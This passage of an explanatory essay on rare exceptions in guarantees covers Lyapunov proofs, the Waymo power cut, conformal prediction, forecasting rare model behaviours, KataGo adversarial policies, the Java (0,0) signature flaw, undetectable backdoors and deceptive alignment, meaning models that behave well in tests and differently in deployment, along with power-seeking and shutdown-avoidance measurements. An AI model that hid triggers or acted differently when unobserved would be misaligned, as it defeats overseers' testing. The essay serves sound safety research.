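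The layers of a neural network can have the same effect. In ReLU(ReLU(x)), the outer ReLU receives exactly 0, where it has its kink, for every negative x. So the numbers inside a network may not have a density even when its inputs do. Automatic differentiation still gives the right gradient for these negative inputs.

Milenkovic and Sacks use noise to distinguish quantities that happen to be zero for particular inputs from those that are zero for all inputs. Their program first shifts all inputs by random amounts of up to about 10⁻⁸, which almost surely removes accidental alignments. If a quantity still can't be distinguished from zero at high precision, the program shifts the inputs again. If the quantity remains indistinguishable from zero, it is very probably zero for all inputs. Developers could use a similar test to find out whether a thin exception is an accident of the data or results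 from how their system processes it.

### Controllers that settle on the exception

In a control system, the inputs depend on what the system did before. A pendulum's state, for example, is its angle and speed, and a controller tries to bring the pendulum to a target state, such as upright and still. Some proofs that a controller succeeds leave out a small ball of states around the target, even though a successful controller keeps the system in that ball almost all the time.

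These proofs use a Lyapunov function, which resembles the energy of a system that is losing energy. Write 0 for the target state and D for a region around it. A Lyapunov function V satisfies

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) < 0 for every other x in D,

where V̇(x) is the rate at which V changes as the system moves through the state x. If such a function exists, the system stays close to the target when it starts close enough, and it approaches the target over time. Any region {V ≤ c} that lies completely inside D is a region of attraction: a system that starts there never leaves it, because V would have to increase, and it eventually reaches the target.

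For example, suppose the state is a single number x that changes at the rate −x, and let V(x) = x². Then V̇(x) = 2x · (−x) = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at the target.

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) train a controller and a neural network V together. A program called dReal then searches D for states that violate the conditions, and any it finds become training examples for the next round. If dReal reports no violations, that result is reliable, but a state it does report may violate only a slightly stricter version of the conditions.

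This causes trouble near the target, where V̇ is close to zero. Suppose dReal uses a tolerance of δ, so it may report any state where V̇ ≥ −δ as a counterexample. In the example, this includes all states with |x| ≤ √(δ/2), which is about 0.0007 if δ is one millionth. A smaller tolerance shrinks this interval but never removes it. *LyZNet* (2024) gives the same explanation for dReal's false counterexamples near the target. According to *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025), numerical errors can also give V or V̇ the wrong sign there, because both are small.

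Chang and colleagues therefore search only outside a tiny ball around the target. They argue that states inside the ball correspond to physically insignificant disturbances, and that leaving them out doesn't affect what the proof shows about states outside it. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) calls this common practice but notes that it is unnecessary with Z3, another solver.

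In the one-dimensional example, let D run from −1 to 1 and let the excluded ball have radius 0.01. The ball takes up 1% of D. A system that starts at 1 reaches the ball after about 4.6 seconds and then stays there. Over an hour, it spends 99.9% of its time in the part of D that the proof leaves out.

The target can even be unstable. Suppose the state changes at the rate

x − 10,000x³.

For |x| above 0.01, V(x) = x² decreases, so a proof that excludes a ball of radius 0.011 succeeds. But inside the ball, any small disturbance pushes the system away from 0, and it settles at 0.01 or −0.01. The proof is still useful, since a robot arm that stops a hundredth of a millimetre from its target is usually good enough, but it would be wrong to say the arm reaches the target. The state could also keep circling inside the ball, which might wear out a motor even though the position error is tiny.

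Huang, Li and Yin (2026), in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, still exclude the ball. They conclude that the system eventually enters the ball and stays there, but the conditions they check don't prove that it stays. For example, let V = x² + 100y², and exclude a ball of radius 0.01. The largest value of V on the ball's surface is 0.01, at (0, 0.01) and (0, −0.01). A system that leaves the ball near one of these points can move sideways while V decreases, and on the horizontal axis V is below 0.01 at every point within 0.1 of the target. The system must eventually return to the ball, but before it does, its distance from the target can reach almost ten times the ball's radius. The conditions do prove that once the system enters the ball, it never leaves the smallest region {V ≤ c} that contains the ball, provided that this region lies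 inside D.

### Proofs that include the target

*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) separately verifies the neighbourhood of the target that earlier work left out. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) also proves this part separately, by splitting the domain into an inner and an outer region. In the inner region, it uses second derivatives at the target to determine how fast the two sides of an inequality approach zero.

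Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, builds the solution into the network. The Lyapunov function has the form

V(x) = V₀(x) · e^G(x),

where V₀ is a simpler function that provably works close to the target, and G is a neural network adjusted so that G(0) = 0. Because the exponential is always positive, V is zero only at the target, whatever the network's weights are.

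Liu then checks V̇/V, the relative rate of decrease, instead of V̇. Some systems also require dividing by a power of the distance from the target. In the example where V is x² and V̇ is −2x², the ratio is −2 at every state except the target, so the margin no longer shrinks to zero.

Suppose now that the state changes at the rate −x + x³. Close to the target, the term −x dominates. Let V₀ = x², and suppose that the slope of G is at most 1 in size. With the term −x alone and no correction G, the ratio would be −2. Within distance ρ of the target, Liu's bound limits the combined effect of x³ and G on the ratio to

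2ρ² + ρ(1 + ρ²).

For ρ = 0.5 this is 1.125. The ratio is therefore at most −0.875 everywhere within 0.5 of the target, except at the target itself. A solver has to check only the states further away, where tiny values cause no difficulty.

Liu's method requires a description of the system in which one simple term dominates near the target and is stable by itself. Many earlier methods needed the stronger assumption that the system approaches its target exponentially fast. Neither accounts for errors in the description, and a deployed controller rounds its numbers, so a real machine may still hover near its target instead of reaching it. But these proofs excluded a ball around the target mainly because of limitations in the solvers, and a different calculation can remove that exclusion.

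### The San Francisco power cut

Exceptions can be rare on average but occur together. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars makes 10,000 trips a day, and each trip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting a traffic light without power. The average is ten such trips a day. If the lights fail independently, nearly every day has fewer than 25 such trips. If the only cause is a power cut that affects the whole city, 999 days out of 1,000 have no such trips, and the remaining day has 10,000. The value of μ(E) is the same in both cases.

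On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected many of Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that nearly a third of the city lost power. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation that it is making the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the number of requests rose sharply. The resulting backlog left some cars waiting so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

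Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) mentions videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point. Waymo eventually paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. It had a rule for them and a way for the car to abstain, and it says this approach had worked in smaller power cuts. The weak point was that the people or systems answering the cars' requests could handle only so many at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they can answer 100 requests a minute. At 10 requests a minute there is no delay. At 150, the backlog grows by 50 a minute, and after an hour a new request waits 30 minutes. The response time therefore depends on how many other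 cars have the same problem, which no test of a single car would show.

The case also shows a limit of abstention. A classifier can withhold its answer without leaving the user worse off, at least if there is time to ask someone else, but a car that stops in a junction to wait for an answer is in the way. Emergency services also most need clear streets during a power cut. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. Waymo's own account leaves out how many requests the cars made and how long they waited, so it can't be used to work out how much of the congestion they caused.

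Waymo's main technical response was to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as an early precaution and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Both changes reduce requests when many would otherwise arrive at once.

### Groups that an average hides

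A failure rate can also be low on average across users but high for some of them. This can happen with conformal prediction, a common way to attach a statistical guarantee to an AI system. The system returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

A developer takes, say, 99 examples with known answers that were not used in training. The developer scores each example by how badly the system's prediction fits the right answer, such as 1 minus the probability that the system assigned to that answer. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new input, the system returns every answer whose score is at most the threshold.

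The guarantee holds because, if the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. With probability 90/100 it is one of the 90 smallest and so does not exceed the threshold. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument doesn't require the inputs to have a density or the system to be accurate, though an inaccurate system returns larger sets.

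This property has the name marginal coverage, because it averages over all inputs. Suppose a hospital uses such a system for 1,000 scans, and 50 of them come from an older machine whose images the system handles poorly. The results could be as follows:

| Scans | Number | Right answer in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer machines | 950 | 890 | 93.7% |
| Older machine | 50 | 10 | 20% |
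| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The guarantee is true, but a patient scanned on the older machine has little reason to trust it. In general, if a group makes up a share g of the inputs and the overall failure rate is μ(E), the failure rate in the group can be as high as

μ(E) / g,

or 100% if this fraction exceeds 1. At 90% coverage, the guarantee therefore tells us nothing about a group that makes up 10% of the inputs or less. For a group that makes up 20%, it guarantees a coverage of only 50%.

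If the developer knows which groups matter, they can set a separate threshold for each. For 90% coverage, each group needs at least nine examples, because with eight or fewer the required rank is higher than the number of examples. A group that makes up 5% of 99 examples would have only about five. The developer could also raise the overall coverage to 99.5%, which ensures 90% in every group that makes up at least 5% of the inputs, including groups nobody thought of. But the sets may then be too large to be useful.

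Without further assumptions, no useful method can provide a 90% guarantee for each individual input if the inputs have a density. The calibration data would almost certainly contain no examples from a tiny enough region around a new input x, so it would look the same even if the right answers there followed a completely different pattern. To be safe against every such pattern, the method would have to include each possible answer at least 90% of the time. A method could do this by returning all possible answers 90% of the time and none otherwise, but that would not be useful.

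Conformal prediction also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, so examples collected on normal days provide no guarantee for the day of a power cut.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Ordinary testing is unlikely to detect a one-in-a-million failure, even though a billion uses would produce about a thousand of them. If a developer tests a system on n random inputs and sees no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand tests without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which would allow up to three million failures in a billion uses. To show that the rate is probably below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

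Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from each test. A language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a dangerous answer the next. The researchers call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. This probability can be small but measurable even if the query's first answer was harmless.

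The forecast concerns the worst queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n,

−log(−log Q(n))

is roughly a straight-line function of log n. They fit this line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test, then extend it to larger n. Suppose, for example, that −log Q is 20 for the worst query in 100 and 10 for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n then halves −log Q, so it is 5 for the worst in 10,000 and 2.5 for the worst in 100,000. The corresponding probabilities rise from two in a billion to 8%. A developer who looked only at the answers in the small test would probably see no sign of this.

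In the first set of experiments, the queries asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They studied four Anthropic models, all from 2024 or earlier, and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error in the base-10 logarithm was 1.7, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250.

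For safety, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the simpler method did so in 72%. Both are less likely to underestimate it than assuming there is no risk because a test found no failures, but a developer who needs to be sure would still have to add a large safety margin.

A second set of experiments is closer to ordinary use. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business might give a model, for assistants in areas such as sales and medicine. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no prompt in the small test had made the model more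 likely than not to choose it. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in real tasks.

The experiments also show that a system can be risky without any single bad query. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

If each query is almost always harmless but occasionally harmful, a developer has no small set of exceptions to find and exclude.

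The forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but extending a line from a thousand queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and the experiments don't show that it stays straight that far. The researchers also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, so a new kind of user or a sudden event could make the forecast wrong. As a partial remedy, they suggest also measuring elicitation probabilities during deployment, so that developers can update the forecast with actual users' queries.

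## Whether adversaries seek out the exceptions

An input in ordinary use is an exception with probability μ(E), but attackers choose their inputs. Suppose the face-recognition system at a locked door wrongly accepts one photograph in a billion. An attacker who finds one of those photographs can open the door every time by holding it up to the camera. The one-in-a-billion figure no longer applies, because the attacker has replaced the usual distribution of inputs with one that gives probability 1 to a single member of E.

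An average-case guarantee limits μ(E), while a worst-case guarantee means that E is empty. People can treat an average-case guarantee as a worst-case one only if nobody chooses inputs because they are exceptions, which is the fifth premise. If somebody does, the risk depends on how much effort it takes to find a member of E.

### The cost of a search

If one input in a million is an exception, a million random tries have a 63% chance of finding at least one. At a thousand tries per second, this takes about 17 minutes. An attacker needs only one such input and can then reuse or publish it.

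Random search is hopeless if exceptions are rare enough, but an attacker may have a better method. Take the earlier network with 20 inputs between 0 and 1,

ReLU(s(x₁) + ... + s(x₂₀) − 19),

and give each s its own centre, where it reaches 1. The output is zero except on a spike that fills at most 10⁻²⁰ of the volume. At a thousand random tries per second, finding the spike would take about three billion years.

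An attacker who can read the values inside the network needs only 250 runs. In each run, the attacker sets all 20 inputs to the same number, going from 0.002 to 0.998 in steps of 0.004. For every input, one of these numbers lies within 0.002 of the centre, where s is at least 0.96. The attacker then sets each input to the number that gave it the highest s. The 20 terms add up to at least 19.2, so the output is at least 0.2.

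An attacker who sees only the final output gets no such help, because the output is zero everywhere outside the spike. Guided search needs an observable quantity that changes as the input approaches E. Most neural networks have one, since their scores change gradually with the input. Gilmer and colleagues used these gradual changes to find errors in a network that had made none on 20 million random inputs.

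*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests attacks that remove some of the moves available to programs that learned poker variants by playing against themselves. Choosing which moves to remove was 2.2 times as effective as removing them at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in a game with 5,531 states.

### A signature made of two zeros

In one case from cryptography, an attacker doesn't need to search for the exception. A digital signature is a pair of numbers (r, s) showing that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. Versions 15 to 18 of the programming language Java accepted the pair (0, 0) as a valid signature for any message from anyone.

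The signature method, ECDSA, uses points on a curve and a rule for adding them. The signer's secret key is a whole number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, meaning d copies of a fixed point G added together. Calculations with ordinary numbers keep only the remainder after division by a large prime n. To sign a message, the signer converts it to a number z and picks a random number k. The horizontal coordinate of the point kG gives r, and

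s = (z + rd) / k.

core.gen.tr's *Psychic Signatures in Java OpenJDK* lists the steps, which require the signer to pick a new k if r or s is 0.

The recipient doesn't know k or d, but can compute

(z/s) · G + (r/s) · Q.

Because Q = dG, this equals ((z + rd)/s) · G, which is kG. The recipient accepts the signature if the horizontal coordinate of this point is r.

Suppose r and s are both 0. The formula is then undefined because it divides by zero. But Java's code calculated the inverse of 0 as 0, as the security writer Hanno Böck explains. This made both coefficients 0 for any message and public key. The sum was therefore the "point at infinity", which acts as the zero of the curve and has no horizontal coordinate. The code then compared 0 with r, which was also 0, and accepted the signature.

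Lean uses the same convention for 1/0, but its theorems include the hypothesis that the denominator isn't zero. The ECDSA standard also excludes zero by requiring the recipient to check first that r and s lie between 1 and n − 1, but the Java code omitted this check.

Ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal the flaw. Honest signers never produce (0, 0), and a random test would almost never include it, because a typical n of 256 bits allows about 10¹⁵⁴ possible pairs. An attacker, however, can enter it deliberately. Madden warned in *CVE-2022-21449* that attackers could forge some of the certificates that protect internet connections, and so intercept and alter messages.

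According to Connect2id, which makes a software library that checks signatures, Madden discovered the flaw in November 2021 and Oracle released a fix on 19 April 2022. People had thought that a format conversion in the library blocked every dangerous signature before it reached Java, but it blocked only the signature in which r and s were both 0. In this arithmetic, any number that leaves no remainder when divided by n counts as zero, including n itself. Requiring r and s to lie between 1 and n − 1 excludes all such numbers, whereas requiring only that they not be 0 still allows n and its multiples.

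### An amateurish player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Its reputation comes from its results in ordinary games, which are evidence of how well it plays on average. Nobody has proved that it plays well in every position.

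Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, which had learned by playing against itself. The adversary instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires running the network on any position but not reading its weights. It trained first against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

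The first adversary exploited the end of the game. Go ends when both players pass. The adversary left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo treated them as if they were captured and passed. The adversary then passed too. Under the scoring rules KataGo was using, territory that contains enemy stones doesn't count, so the adversary won. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's.

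Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch worked because it is an exact rule against every premature pass, including ones the adversary had not tried.

The researchers repeated the attack on the patched version, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that loops around and connects to itself, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against patched KataGo without search. It also won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched version with ten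 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games.

The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by producing positions that KataGo misjudges. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's creator David Wu suggested that programs of this type struggle with looped groups, which are normally very rare. Self-play training doesn't fix this, because an opponent that misjudges these groups in the same way has no reason to aim for them.

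Finding the weakness took a lot of computing. Training the second adversary took 2,223 days of computing on one graphics processor, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo. But the weakness is easy to exploit once found. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone.

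### Defences that stopped only known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with looped groups. The adversary's success fell to 0 wins in 50 games against a later version with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by exploiting looped groups but in a slightly different way.

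Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on looped positions, which the developers had continued and expanded. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The table shows how often new adversaries won.

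| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped positions, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Looped positions, December 2023 version | Looped group | 4,096 | 65% |
| Looped positions, May 2024 version | Looped group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Looped group, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Looped group, same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
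| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Looped group, adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Looped group | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. This happened even though KataGo's network receives information about which moves that rule forbids.

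The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks by training adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. But the separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computing used for the whole defence. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. So far, the patch that has worked is the exact rule about passing, while training on examples has mostly stopped attacks similar to those examples.

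*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern in a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining reduced an attack's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a newly trained attacker then found a different weak point. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) and *AutoDojo* (2026) describe a similar problem in language models, where defences tested on fixed attacks have done much worse against adaptive ones.

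KataGo adopted transformers in summer 2026, and AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that it now misreads complicated fights less often. But the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was also vulnerable to attacks, so the new design alone is no reason to expect KataGo to resist them.

The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. In the deciding game he planned to avoid fights and secure territory, so the match was a test of ordinary strength rather than an attack on a known weakness.

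### Exceptions that attackers cannot find

An exception helps attackers only if they can find and submit it. Outsiders with a copy of KataGo found its exceptions with the resources they had. An exception is unreachable if nobody can submit it, and hidden if some people can trigger it but others have no practical way to find it.

The best evidence that an exception is unreachable is a proof about the possible inputs. For example, no attacker can submit x = 1/3 to a machine that can't store it. Cryptographic assumptions are weaker evidence, but people have tested some of them for decades.

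A search that finds no exceptions gives even weaker assurance. Nikolaou and colleagues found no colliding prompts, but a better search might. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they trained a program to look for them.

### Backdoors that only their maker can open

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that exceptions can be hidden. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor that lets it change the classifier's answer on any application by altering the application slightly. It could then sell loan applicants advice, such as which last digits to use in the loan amount.

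One construction uses digital signatures. The company treats most of the application as a message and some unimportant digits as a possible signature. The classifier checks the signature against the company's public key. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it works normally.

Random guessing is very unlikely to produce a valid signature. With ECDSA and a 256-bit n, about 10⁷⁷ of the 10¹⁵⁴ possible pairs are valid signatures for a given message, so a random pair is valid with probability about 10⁻⁷⁷. Guided search doesn't help either, because if a signature scheme is secure, nobody can work towards a valid signature without the secret key.

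Goldwasser and colleagues show that such a backdoor can exist in any classifier if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, even if it can read the whole network. Seeing some of the company's altered applications doesn't help anyone alter a new one.

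The signature check may still be visible in the network, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise it. An expert who found it could run it on every application and reject those with a valid signature. The secrecy also depends on the check being correct. If it accepted (0, 0) as a signature, as Java's did, anyone could use the backdoor.

A different construction hides the existence of the backdoor as well. It applies to a classifier with one hidden layer, which answers yes or no according to the sign of

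Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

An honest developer draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest one first chooses a secret vector v, then draws vectors gᵢ that look random but for which gᵢ · v is always very close to a whole number plus ½. Adding v to an input moves every cosine by half a period. Because

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt),

nearly every term is reversed, and so is the answer. Everything else about the training is honest.

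Telling these vectors from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same problems being hard. But anyone who sees an application before and after the change can obtain v by subtracting one from the other. Ordinary training of a deep network also changes the first layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would persist through such training.

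This result limits verifiers too. Suppose honest training produces robust classifiers, and a fast, sound verifier certifies most of them. It can't certify the classifiers with backdoors, because every input to those has a nearby input with the opposite answer. The verifier would therefore distinguish the two groups, which the theorem rules out for any efficient method. So a fast, sound verifier can certify almost none of the honestly trained classifiers, even though they are robust. This argument doesn't apply to slow verifiers.

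The bank has some defences that don't require finding the backdoor. It can supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company used them. It can also make several copies of each application, add different random noise to each copy, and average the answers, which removes the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. But a company that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

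### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find the exception in advance may still be able to recognise it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier f.
2. Chance selects an input x* from that distribution as the trigger.
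3. The attacker chooses a second classifier f* that gives a different answer from f at x*, but differs from f with probability at most ε on a random input.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, and has to decide which.

The defender can read the classifier f but doesn't know what the original looked like. The trigger x* must be random, because an attacker who could choose x* before choosing f could start with a classifier that has a special case at x* and remove it. The defender then couldn't tell which version was the original.

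With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the classifiers that the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs to which those classifiers can give every possible combination of answers. The defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to

VC dimension × ε,

up to the 50% that guessing would give. If the VC dimension is 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in a billion is easy to catch, while one that affects an input in a thousand may not be. A smaller exception set makes the trigger harder to find by random testing, but easier to recognise when it arrives.

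A defender can detect a very rare exception because it requires an unusual classifier. The defender draws a random sample of inputs, small enough that the backdoor probably affects none of them, and records the classifier's answers. The defender then uses these answers to predict what a more typical classifier would answer on a suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the classifier's actual answer.

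This method can take exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the classifiers from examples. Some classifiers, such as decision trees, allow an even faster defence. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, so the defender can count the questions and reject the input if there are too many.

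For example, suppose that inputs are random strings of bits, each question concerns one bit, and each tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A leaf 30 questions deep receives one input in 2³⁰, so at most about one input in a million needs 30 questions or more. Suppose also that f and f* differ on fewer than one input in 2⁶⁰. If f needs a questions for x* and f* needs b, the two trees also differ on every other input that gives the same answers to those questions, which is at least one input in 2^(a + b). So a + b is more than 60, and at least one of the trees needs 30 questions or more for x*. That tree is probably f*, because x* is random and f is therefore very unlikely to need so many. A defender who rejects every input for which f* needs 30 questions or more will therefore catch nearly every trigger and reject almost no ordinary inputs.

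However, no fast defence works for every program of moderate size if one-way functions exist and programs can be obfuscated. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that its behaviour stays the same but its code doesn't reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from. The attacker can then insert a special case that no efficient defender can recognise, even when given the trigger. Neural networks can carry out the same computations as such programs, so some neural networks have no fast defence either.

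*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers can't hide a backdoor this well if they can influence training only through the labels of some examples. The attack works only if training can teach the model to recognise the triggers, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, and neither did better than chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem. But the defender needs examples of triggers, and a defender who has never seen an attack may not have any. Attackers who can write the weights directly or control the random numbers can still use the constructions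 of Goldwasser and colleagues.

### When the model recognises the rare input

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when there are signs that it is in training and to behave differently when those signs are missing. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which f* doesn't cooperate. No attacker has to find x*, because f* itself recognises it.

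If a model misbehaves only on inputs that don't look like tests, testing gives little information about deployment. Even millions of passed tests would limit the failure rate only for inputs that look like tests. The failure rate in deployment could be anything up to 100%, since the exceptions may be rare in the developer's tests but common in use. The environment-dependent networks of Szász and colleagues behave similarly, but the hardware or software triggers the change.

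The defences don't transfer directly to deceptive models, because the trigger in the game is random, whereas a deceptive model's triggers would result from its design and training data. Training a new model on the suspicious model's answers is also less reassuring than in the game, because a similar learning process may have produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for methods that examine how a model computes its answer, as the defender does by counting questions in a decision tree. Such a method might detect the part of a network that distinguishes training from deployment, but they have few examples of such defences.

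They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, though a trained network could be hard to understand in a looser sense. The developer also has information that the defender in the game lacks, including the training data and a record of the whole training process. In their obfuscated example, a defender who had the secret key used to build the program could easily detect the trigger. None of these results shows that any existing model is deceptive.

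## How a guarantee should state its exceptions

If attackers may search for the exceptions, a user needs to know whether a particular input is an exception and what the system will do with it, not only that exceptions are few. A guarantee can provide this information as a condition to check, a computed region, a probability or a rule for refusing to answer. Sometimes a developer can instead redesign the calculation so that it has no exceptions.

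### Conditions that a user can check

A geometry prover gives its exceptions as conditions such as u₁u₃ ≠ 0, which anyone can check by substituting the coordinates of a figure. The theorem holds for any figure that meets these conditions, even if an opponent picked it.

Control systems allow similar conditions. Suppose a car is d metres from an obstacle, approaches it at v metres per second, and can slow down by b metres per second every second. It can stop in time if

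v²/2b ≤ d.

At a speed of v = 10 m/s and a braking deceleration of b = 5 m/s², the car needs 10 metres to stop. While the car brakes, its stopping distance and its distance from the obstacle shrink by the same amount, so if it had enough room to stop when it began braking, it still does.

For more complicated machines, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a neural network V to use in place of v²/2b − d. A verifier has to prove that every state with V ≤ 0 is safe, and that from any such state a backup controller always moves the system to another state with V ≤ 0. In use, the ordinary controller may act only if the predicted next state has V ≤ 0; otherwise the backup controller acts. A system that starts with V ≤ 0 therefore never leaves the safe region. The method produced no safety violations in tests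 on a small self-driving racing car.

Checking such a condition takes a few quick calculations, but finding and proving it can take a long time. The condition may also exclude far more than necessary, as Wu's method did with right-angled triangles. The most serious failure is a condition proved for the wrong model. Clement and colleagues' proof is about a neural network model of the car's motion, and it applies to the real car only if the network matches the car's motion throughout the region. On a wet road where b falls to 2.5, the car in the example needs 20 metres to stop, and the old condition would allow it to drive too close.

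### Regions that a program computes

When nobody can find a simple condition, a program can compute a region of inputs on which the property holds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, do this for ReLU networks:

1. The program starts with a box of inputs and a requirement on the outputs, such as "class 1 has the highest score", written as a list of inequalities.
2. For each inequality, it computes a linear function of the inputs that is never larger than the quantity that has to be positive. Wherever all these linear functions are positive, the requirement holds. These inputs form a region with flat sides.
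3. It estimates by sampling which box still has the largest volume of good inputs outside the proved region. It cuts that box in two, either across one input or according to whether a chosen ReLU receives a positive number, and computes new linear functions for both halves.
4. It stops when the proved regions fill a chosen share p of the original box, or when it reaches a limit on the number of cuts.

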